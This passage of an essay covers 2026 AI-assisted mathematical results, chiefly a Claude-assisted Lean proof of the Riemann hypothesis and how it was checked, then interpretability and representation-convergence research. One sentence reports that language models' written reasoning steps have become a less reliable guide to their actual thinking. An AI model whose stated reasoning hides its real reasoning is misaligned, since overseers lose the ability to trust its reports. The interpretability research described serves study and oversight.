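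The proof may also leave something out. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so that work on the rest can continue. The American Institute of Mathematics, for example, has a Lean file that states the Riemann hypothesis with `sorry` where the proof should be. An author can also add the conclusion itself as an axiom. To guard against both, Lean can list everything a theorem assumes. Most of modern mathematics needs only three standard axioms. Roughly, they let one treat equivalent statements as equal, treat equivalent objects as a single object, and pick an element from anything that isn't empty.

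The hardest mistake for a machine to catch is a formal statement that doesn't mean what its readers think. Suppose a file defines a function called "zeta" that, as a placeholder, equals 1 everywhere. That function has no zeros, so the claim that all its zeros lie on a particular line is true and very easy to prove. Lean would accept the proof, although it has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. In 2025 Logan announced a formalisation in *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* that compiled fully and contained no `sorry`, but the hypothesis was still open more than a year later. People have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are short even when the proof is very long.

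Formal checking can also help people understand a proof. In December 2020 the German mathematician Peter Scholze publicly asked for a computer check of a theorem he thought might be his most important. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that he wasn't entirely sure of the proof. Johan Commelin led a team that worked through the proof in Lean, and Scholze said halfway through that the work had shown him what made his argument work.

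### Two results that people absorbed quickly

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its language models had settled a problem about distances that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The newsletter Understanding AI calls this the first time a language model has resolved a somewhat famous problem.

Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with spacing 1 has 180 such pairs, because each point away from the edges has four neighbours at distance 1. A large grid with spacing one fifth has more pairs for the same number of points. Each point away from the edges then has 12 neighbours at distance 1, four of them five spaces away in a straight line and eight of them three spaces away in one direction and four in the other. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could have many more pairs than a well-chosen grid,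 so that for any fixed power of *n* above 1, such as n^1.01, the number of pairs is below that power once *n* is large enough. A counterexample must therefore have more pairs than some such power for arbitrarily large *n*.

This sort of result is comparatively easy to learn from, because it usually comes with a method for placing the points, and anyone who follows it can count the distances. It fits the second reading of the original claim, that machines find new ideas that people can learn.

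The August result is better documented. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and Gauss's method gives an estimate of about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). Each relevant zero adds a wave to the error in such estimates. The size of the wave grows like X^r, where X is how far one has counted and r is a number called the real part of the zero. The Riemann hypothesis is that r is ½ for all these zeros, which would put them on one "critical line" and keep the error close to the square root of X. When X is a million, the square root is 1,000 and the error is about 129.

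By 2020 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its language model Claude had raised this proven minimum to 67.2 per cent. An employee who is not a mathematician had asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. Its first 650 ideas failed. When the employee asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. The copies ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work, while the employee mostly sent encouragement.

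The central idea builds on a short argument Hugh Montgomery published in 1973. Zeros can in principle coincide, so each distinct zero has a multiplicity *m*, the number of times it is counted.

1. Assume the Riemann hypothesis, and take a large number N of zeros. A calculation with primes then shows that the squares of the multiplicities add up to at most about 4N/3.
2. For each distinct zero, work out 2m − m². This is 1 if m is 1, 0 if m is 2, and negative if m is larger.
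3. The sum of these values is therefore no greater than the number of zeros with multiplicity 1.
4. The multiplicities add up to N, so the sum is at least 2N − 4N/3, which is 2N/3.
5. So at least two thirds of the zeros have multiplicity 1.

Other mathematicians had shown that the calculation with primes still works without the hypothesis, but zeros off the line can contribute negative terms and spoil the first step. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) puts the contributions into a matrix, a large table of numbers, and no longer requires each term to be positive. The zeros on the line make up a part of the matrix whose rank, a measure of its complexity, is at most the number of distinct zeros there. Each pair of zeros off the line adds only one positive direction and one negative direction. An inequality for matrices then replaces 2m − m² and again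 gives two thirds, now as the share of zeros on the line and with no assumption. A better choice of test functions raises the figure slightly.

People understood the proof within days. Two mathematicians at Anthropic restated it concisely for experts, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. In September the mathematician Youness Lamzouri published a new proof of the two-thirds bound. According to the paper, its method can go little further because an argument that uses only the same information could never show that more than 68.2 per cent of the zeros have multiplicity 1.

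The result modestly supports the second reading. The matrix argument was new and learnable, but it combined existing work. Two of the mathematicians involved in that work had already asked what would follow if Montgomery's proof could do without the hypothesis. The machine answered their question with tools that any student of linear algebra learns, though nobody had combined them for this purpose before.

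### Navier–Stokes and the October release

In the autumn, results came faster than mathematicians could read them. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions, or whether a smooth flow can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had formalized the whole result in Lean. Enter.co puts the reported cost at $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel.

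This is the closest thing so far to the network of computers that Vinge imagined in 1993, though that does not imply that it woke up. The figures are evidence for the first reading, which concerns speed and volume. They are weaker evidence for new kinds of thought, because a small team was pursuing a similar approach. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress that he and Levent Alpöge had made with a research programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In November the two announced a solution stronger than OpenAI's.

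On 6 October OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) counts manuscripts, while Understanding AI's figure of 706 is for significant results. Early press reports of more than 300 findings are compatible with both figures. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

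If a specialist needed two weeks to referee each manuscript, one person would need almost 28 years for all 722, while 722 specialists could finish in two weeks. People can therefore handle the volume by dividing the work, if enough of them have the time. Checking the formal proofs is much quicker. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) writes that he downloaded all of them and confirmed that they were internally consistent, though he hadn't understood any.

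One of the October results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It states that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1, without requiring them to equal ½. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. Yet researchers who examined the proof found many familiar ideas. Keating said it "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. Of these, only a lack of mental capacity suggests a human limit, and even that is a limit on finding the combination, since mathematicians could recognise the ideas once they had been combined.

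### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. According to the timeline in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), serious work began on 6 October. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when several methods came together, and the generalised result followed a day later.

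Alpöge described what he and Claude each contributed in a letter that thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He credited himself with the plan of combining two different ideas from a simpler setting and with finding the right place to apply them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reported that he also admitted to a limited command of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. Automorphic forms are highly symmetric functions that are central to modern number theory.

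One example he gave of Claude's contribution starts from an argument that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counted with multiplicity. To put an upper limit on the number of points in a set, a mathematician builds a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere but has a zero of high multiplicity at each point. If its degree is 1,000 and each multiplicity is at least 10, there can be at most 100 points.

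Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Mathematicians detect the multiplicity of a polynomial's zero by differentiating, but there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof uses divisibility instead. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ must be at least 1,024 in size, so an object that is both highly divisible and small leads to a contradiction. To build such objects, the proof repeatedly applies a theta lift, an operation that turns one automorphic form into another. Each lift adds some divisibility, but the errors grow as the square of the number of lifts.

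Claude suggested that the number of lifts should be about √X. A toy calculation shows why that is a natural choice. Suppose that a chain of *m* lifts multiplies the error E in the count of primes by *m*, and that the rest of the argument limits the product to X + m². Then

E ≤ X/m + m.

If X is a million, either 100 or 10,000 lifts limit E to 10,100. The lowest limit is 2,000, which takes 1,000 lifts, the square root of a million. The real proof is far more complicated. Alpöge wrote that he could have given tens of such examples, but chose this one because he expected it to astonish fellow mathematicians. They would have to understand the suggestion to be astonished by it.

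### How people checked a proof that nobody had read

Alpöge released Lean code rather than a conventional paper. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. That averages nearly five lines a second between 6 October and 16 November.

Many early reports added that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November Alpöge explained that the figure was a joke and apologised for the confusion. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him calling the code "full of garbage obviously", though he pointed out that it compiled. The joke was about the length of a write-up, so withdrawing the figure did not affect the proof.

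James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, told reporters on the first day that he was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct. In the report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he also warned that people must make sure a Lean check proves what they want it to prove. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, and the non-profit that develops Lean jointly declared full confidence in the proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the most detailed checks, which Enter.co and Head Topics describe.

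| Possible fault | What Sutherland found |
|---|---|
| The formal statement has the wrong meaning | The proof targets the library's own definition of the Riemann hypothesis |
| The proof has a gap or assumes its conclusion | All the files compile, and the five main theorems use only the three standard axioms |
| The kernel has a bug | Two independently written checkers accepted the proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in just over three |
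| The released files don't produce the proof that was checked | A rebuild on an isolated machine matched it exactly, over more than 61.5 billion bytes |

People wrote the library's definition before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they developed the theory of these functions and formally stated the hypothesis.

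These checks answer half of Tymoczko's question. Belief in the theorem still depends on evidence that machines work properly, as it did in 1976, but now several independent programs agree, and none relies on the system that found the proof. The critics of 1976 would, however, have a much stronger complaint about whether people can read the proof. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has done much to promote Lean, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* repeats an objection from Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said that mathematics is about the question why and that the proof does not answer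 it at all.

The Clay prize rules reflect a similar standard. They require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a Lean check is not enough.

A rival proof shows that a long argument can be unreliable even if a human wrote it. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, let others release a 940-page draft that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. He described it as unfit for submission. About ninety people and their AI programs translated it into Lean and, McBurnett reports, found 293 statements that were false as printed, along with a crucial step that was equivalent to the hypothesis. Specialists could read Masullo's argument, but unlike Alpöge's unreadable proof, it did not establish the theorem.

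### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two shorter versions of the proof, one written to be readable and the other to be compact. Both prove the same results as the original, according to Techno-Science (2026). The table shows how long one person would need to read each version at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, every day of the year.

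| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,374,215 | 16.5 years |
| Readable, 25 November | about 300,000 | 104 days |
| Compact, 25 November | about 76,000 | 26 days |

The length of the first proof is a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty. Some short statements have only enormous proofs, but this was not one of them, since within five days more than 99 per cent of the lines turned out to be unnecessary. The estimate for the compact version is too optimistic, because ten seconds is enough to read a line of Lean but not to see why it is there. Compact code can also be harder to follow than code four times as long.

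Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has done the most to put the proof into ordinary mathematics. By 26 November he had finished an independent check of the compact version. He has also published a 265-page exposition, which Claude and two other AI systems wrote at his direction, and a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. According to Root.cz, a Czech technology site, his analysis explains the basic argument in 15 steps. The longer exposition is incomplete because several intermediate results still lack a readable proof.

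Other accounts appeared in the same ten days. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that marks the steps taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki linked an interactive map of the argument to the code and prepared a 1,155-page version, and another project published a 1,687-page version. By the beginning of December, no one had completed an independent human review of any full account.

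Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had argued that summer that mathematicians should prepare for this situation. In a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, he predicted that proofs would go from scarce to abundant. He wanted the profession to give less credit for proving something first and more for what he called proof digestion, which covers explaining, refereeing and publishing a proof and finding its natural form. He considered the last stage, when a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof", the most valuable. He also judged AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed", because AI-written explanations tend to give too much space to trivial steps and too little to interesting ones. This is a reason to be cautious about the new write-ups, since AI systems drafted much of their text.

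Mathematicians can take a long time to absorb a proof even when no computer is involved. In 1799 the Italian mathematician Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. It had a gap, and most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 the Norwegian Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages.

### Whether the proof contains concepts beyond people

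In March 2026 Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. A machine-found proof that used a new type of mathematics would be stronger evidence that machines can develop superhuman concepts, because it would contain concepts that nobody has yet learned. A new connection could join ideas that specialists already have, even if it was hard to find.

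The early evidence favours a new connection, though not decisively. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist who looked at an AI-assisted breakdown of the proof, wrote that it basically contains all the number theory of the last 50 years, in every branch. Tao's preliminary impression was that it draws on the full power of modern work in several of the field's deepest areas. If so, the proof rests on structures that people built, and its unfamiliar part is how it joins and repeats them. But Keating thought at first glance that the new proof did something completely different from the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. A chain of √X theta lifts may also turn out to deserve its own name and theory.

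In either case, the proof does not support the third reading, that machines can have concepts people could never acquire. Litt was right that no human understood the proof yet, but he said so within days of its release, far too soon to tell whether people were unable to learn it or just hadn't had time. People can already state the main strategy, divide it into steps, and say which steps remain obscure, which suggests that the proof can be learned. Alpöge himself expects it to be massively simplified. He takes its difficulty as a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and he hopes the proof will help them find those concepts.

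The proof does show a more practical limit. A specialist can master only part of modern number theory, and Alpöge had not mastered every part that his own proof used. Claude could draw on all of them at once. Perhaps no one will ever hold the whole argument in mind in the detail that Lean requires, just as no one holds the whole classification of finite simple groups. A community of specialists might still understand it piece by piece. Whether that counts as human understanding depends on whether someone has to see how the pieces fit together.

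It will also be hard to tell when people have understood the proof. On 29 November the company Axiom announced that the method had been extended to further families of functions, assuming three published theorems. Before 2026, extending a proof so quickly would have been good evidence that mathematicians had mastered its ideas. Now that AI systems can write both the extension and the exposition, a quick extension may show only that the systems can use those ideas. A better test would be similar to the one the chess grandmasters took. A mathematician who had studied the proof would have to apply its ideas, without a machine's help, to a problem the proof does not cover.

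## Whether a neural network's concepts can be put into human terms

Mathematicians can search a machine's proof for new ideas because the proof is written down. A neural network's concepts, if it has any, exist as numbers that it calculates on the way to an answer, and most of them are never expressed in words. To learn whether people share those concepts, researchers have to find them among the numbers and then work out what they mean.

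### How a list of numbers can hold a concept

Schut and colleagues looked for AlphaZero's concepts as directions among the numbers in one of its layers. If a layer has only two numbers, each input is a point on a sheet of graph paper. Real networks use thousands of numbers, but the geometry works in the same way. Suppose a tiny network represents four animals like this:

| Animal | First number | Second number | Second minus first | Sum |
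|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Shark | 4 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Sparrow | 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Horse | 6 | 4 | −2 | 10 |

The difference between the two numbers separates the fish from the other animals, which neither number does alone. The sum separates the small animals from the large ones. The network therefore represents two concepts as directions on the graph paper. Animals that live in water lie further up and to the left, and larger animals lie further up and to the right.

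A researcher who didn't know this could find the first direction from examples. The average position of the two fish is (2.5, 4.5), and the average of the other two animals is (4.5, 2.5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (−2, 2). If a new animal appears at (4, 5), the researcher scores it against this direction, as Schut and colleagues did with chess positions:

(4 × −2) + (5 × 2) = 2.

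The total is positive, so the new animal is on the same side as the fish.

The researcher can also use the direction to change what the network represents. Adding (−2, 2) to the horse moves it to (4, 6), where the shark is. This changes the animal's habitat to water but keeps its size the same. If the network then answers questions about the horse as though it were a shark, it must be using that direction, so the pattern the researcher found is not just a coincidence.

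Researchers extract directions from language models in much the same way. In one method, they prompt a model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, record the model's internal activations just before it answers, and subtract the average activations for 100 other concepts. They can also fit a linear probe, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero. Both methods start with a concept that people already have.

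A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the lists of numbers a language model produces. Adding together a few of these directions approximately reproduces any one of those lists. The dictionary can contain more directions than a list has numbers because only a few are active at a time. People, or another language model, then try to name each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

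### When an unnamed direction is a new concept

Some directions never get a convincing name. It is tempting to count them as concepts that humans lack, but there are duller explanations. In the animal example, the direction (3, 1) gives the salmon 6, the sparrow 10, the shark 18 and the horse 22. English has no word for that ranking. But if *x* and *y* are the two numbers,

3x + y = 2(x + y) + (x − y),

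so the direction only mixes size with living out of water. Other unnamed directions may be fragments of a familiar concept or accidents of how the autoencoder learned its dictionary. Some may be bookkeeping. Language models keep track of how many characters a line of text contains, for example, and a direction for this would puzzle anyone who hadn't thought of line breaks.

The names people give to parts of a network can mislead too. In 2017 OpenAI found a single number in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) warn in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that such a label encourages people to assume the network has the human concept. The network more likely has its own concept, which overlaps with the human one but differs in ways nobody has examined.

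Good evidence that a model has a concept people lack would have to show four things:

1. The direction responds consistently to new inputs and turns up again when researchers repeat the extraction.
2. Changing it changes the model's answers in a predictable way.
3. The model does some task better with it than without it.
4. No manageable combination of human concepts does the same job.

An unnamed direction may meet none of these conditions. The chess concepts that Schut and colleagues taught to grandmasters met versions of the last two, but they were learnable. Evidence that a concept is unlearnable would also need to show that people still fail to learn it after serious attempts to teach them.

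### Why different learners might reach the same concepts

According to the essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, the natural abstraction hypothesis is that basic features of the world lead almost all kinds of mind to the same categories. The hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, implies that wholly alien concepts will be rare. For example, a gas in a box contains an enormous number of molecules, but most of what matters about it outside the box depends on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Any learner that has to predict the gas with little computation has a reason to find those quantities, whatever the learner is made of.

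According to the essay, this will probably work better for some concepts than for others. Physics has changed radically since ancient Greece, while people's idea of a dog has hardly changed. A more advanced machine might therefore keep roughly the human concept of a dog but replace the concepts of human physics. It might also invent concepts for purposes that people have never had, much as nobody needed the concept of a pawn before there was a game that used it.

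Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made the related and measurable prediction that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should end up representing that world.

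Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect neural networks' representations to become more alike. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Larger networks are more likely to be capable of expressing the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which leaves fewer possible representations.

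They also showed mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world. For two things *a* and *b*, their calculation uses the quantity

log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))],

which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If dogs appear in 10 per cent of scenes, leads in 5 per cent and both in 4 per cent, the ratio is 0.04 ÷ 0.005, or 8. Suppose every scene has exactly one photograph and one caption, and neither loses any information. The ratio is then 8 in both collections. Some common training methods make a network place things closer together when this ratio is high, so a vision network and a language network would arrive at the same arrangement.

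Real captions leave out most of a scene. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that language may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no picture obviously expresses a belief in freedom of speech. Two networks can't converge on information that only one of them receives. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased the agreement between vision and language networks, as this explanation predicts.

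### How researchers measure convergence

The numbers in two networks have no common meaning, so researchers can't compare them one by one. Huh and colleagues compared which items each network places near one another, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For an image of a lighthouse, say, they would find the 10 images closest to it in the vision network, then the 10 captions closest to its caption in the language network. If three of those images belong with three of those captions, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all the items. Identical arrangements score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.01.

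By this measure, language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with vision models. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. Human perception fits the pattern at least for colour. The distances between colours that networks learned from text, and those the researchers calculated from images, both roughly matched how similar the colours look to people.

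The highest score between vision and language was only 0.16, so fewer than two in 10 neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

Researchers have since disagreed about what the scores mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging towards. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from the networks' size. Longer lists of numbers can look similar by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their best match tends to score higher even if the networks have nothing in common.

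To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs so that images no longer went with their own captions, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what the mismatched pairs produced. One common measure, CKA, compares the whole arrangement of items at once. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly resemble each other in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between items or the overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this, reporting that relations across the whole arrangement also converge after correction. It agrees that convergence weakens when the distances have to match more exactly.

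*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questioned how close the neighbours were. In a collection of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. In a much larger collection, a vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their neighbours don't match even though both are sensible. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

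That agreement is still far above chance, which also falls as the collection grows. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, agreement held steady. So language and vision models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement with vision models no longer rose as language models became newer and stronger, and that richer captions did not close the gap. They compare the result to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, such as a tick's world of warmth or a bat's world of echoes, and that these worlds only partly overlap.

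Similar representations also don't guarantee similar reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion adjustable numbers. Their representations were most similar in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models scored 0.864 on CKA, while trained ones scored 0.612. The paper concludes that learning makes models less alike. But CKA scores rise easily by chance, so the comparison is better evidence that a high score may have little to do with learning.

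These results are only indirect evidence about whether machines will share human concepts, because the images and captions come from people, who chose what to photograph and what to say about it. Two networks could arrive at the same categories because of how the world is or because of those human choices. AlphaZero provides clearer evidence because it rediscovered many human chess concepts without seeing a human game, but it only had to model chess, which is a small domain.

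### Better vision, less human vision

Other research compares networks directly with people and monkeys. For several years, vision networks that recognised objects more accurately also better predicted how neurons respond in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain involved in object recognition. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, reported that this trend had reversed.

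Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, measured the reversal using networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As networks approached 70 per cent accuracy, they became better models of the monkey neurons, until the best explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate networks explained less. In a second set of recordings, a 2023 network that recognised objects better than people matched the neurons no better than a much weaker network from 2019.

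The researchers also asked people to mark the parts of each photograph that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's answer. The best match, from a moderately accurate network, captured about half of the variation in the human markings. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which often relied on background textures and watermarks. *The challenge of representation learning* (2023) found that more accurate networks were no better at predicting how similar people judge two things to look, and *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) cites another study with a compatible result.

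Gröger and colleagues point out that the choice of measure can change which networks look most like a brain, which is a reason for caution. But the decline appears in two sets of neural recordings and in the human markings, so a quirk of one measure is unlikely to explain all of it.

The findings on convergence and divergence can both be right, because networks can become more like one another while becoming less like people, for instance if they all learn to use watermarks as cues. The level of detail also affects how similar a network and a person appear. Both may group dogs together but recognise them by different features.

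The training task may explain more of the difference. Huh and colleagues expected convergence only among systems that perform well on many tasks, and warned that a system built for one purpose might find shortcuts. Linsley and colleagues took most of their networks from a library whose networks had all received their final training on ImageNet, a single task. Huh and colleagues also found that vision models trained on images and text together agreed less with language models after further training on ImageNet, which suggests that such training can reduce convergence.

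A network can also be highly accurate and still use the features people use. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects while giving weight to the parts of the image that people had marked. The networks then relied on parts of the image more similar to those people rely on, and also matched the monkey neurons better. The gap therefore depends at least partly on what people train networks to do.

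The divergence studies count against the prediction that everyday perceptual concepts will stay roughly human, but they provide little evidence of concepts beyond human reach. Linsley and colleagues describe some of the networks' strategies as inscrutable, but a person could understand and use the watermark shortcut after learning that photographs of some animal usually carry a particular watermark.

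### New words for machine concepts

If a network has a useful concept without a name, people could give it one, and Hewitt and colleagues argue that they will often need to. They say some concepts belong only to humans, some belong only to machines, and those that seem to be shared usually differ. They reject the view that these differences will disappear automatically as models get larger. They argue that a machine that surpasses people must by definition do something people don't yet know how to do. That is true of its abilities, but the machine may not have new concepts, because it may simply do familiar things faster.

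One objection to inventing words for machine concepts is that people can already describe anything new by combining existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but think the descriptions would often be too long to use. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what they meant each time, and could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". A good new word also leaves out enough detail to be useful in many situations. But if existing words can describe every machine concept, new words only save time and make combinations easier. They don't give people access to concepts that were previously beyond them.

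Hewitt and colleagues tested a method on Gemma, Google's language model. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. The researchers added a new word with its own list and used it in ordinary English requests. They gave the model pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusted the new word's numbers until the word made the preferred kind of answer more likely. They changed nothing else in the model, so it handled requests without the new word as before.

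Two of their three experiments taught the model a human concept. In the first, the new word meant keeping to a requested length. Gemma's answers never met the length limits in the test requests without the word, but many did when it was included. In the second, the new word meant giving a different answer. The researchers asked the model to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random would have a 69 per cent chance of finding the right number within 10 guesses. Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance was only about 20 per cent. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

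The third experiment instead gave people a word for one of the machine's concepts. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and the researchers trained a new word on the best and worst of them, so that it stood for the kind of answer Gemma scores highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The refusal fits the word's meaning, because Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores. Across 50 answers of each kind, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for the "extremely" good answers and 3.2 for the "extremely not" good ones.

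The experiment shows that people can use a word for a machine's standard before they know exactly what the standard is, and can learn about it by trying the word in different sentences. Davidson doubted that anyone could recognise a concept that resisted translation completely, but here the unfamiliar word appears among familiar ones, which helps people begin to work out its meaning. The difference in scores was modest, though, and what people learned about Gemma's taste was easy to put into English. Hewitt and colleagues say that a successful new word must refer to something just beyond what people currently understand. Their method therefore suits concepts that people can learn, and leaves open whether any concepts are unlearnable.

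### What a model could say but doesn't

Another approach is to read the reasoning steps that many language models write out before they answer. OpenAI reports, however, that these steps have become a less reliable guide to its models' thinking. Researchers therefore also look for concepts that a model uses but does not write down.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method for this called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which was tested mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

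1. They take the list of numbers at one layer of the model and calculate how a tiny change in it would affect the model's final layer, at the same point in the text and at later ones.
2. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts. This removes effects that depend on one context and leaves the general tendency of a change to make the model say something.
3. They combine the average with the model's own table for turning numbers into words. This gives one direction for every token, which is a word or part of a word, in the model's vocabulary.
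4. To read the model, they compare its current numbers with each of these directions and rank the tokens.

For example, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 similar questions with one unspoken step, random swaps of this kind changed the answer to match the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in a smaller model. In a three-step sum, the lens showed 21, then 42, then the answer, 49, at successively later layers.

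Gurnee and colleagues call the part of a representation that they can build from a small number of these word directions the J-space. It accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's numbers at any layer. Even for a named concept, about 93 per cent of the model's representation lay outside the J-space. Yet the small part inside had most of the effect on what the model said about the concept. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then replaced part of the representation of its choice with the corresponding part for another item. Replacing the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the part outside, with a change of the same size, did so in only 5 per cent.

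Activity outside the J-space also affects what the model does. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model said French when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to the one between thoughts that people can describe and the brain activity that adjusts their posture without their noticing.

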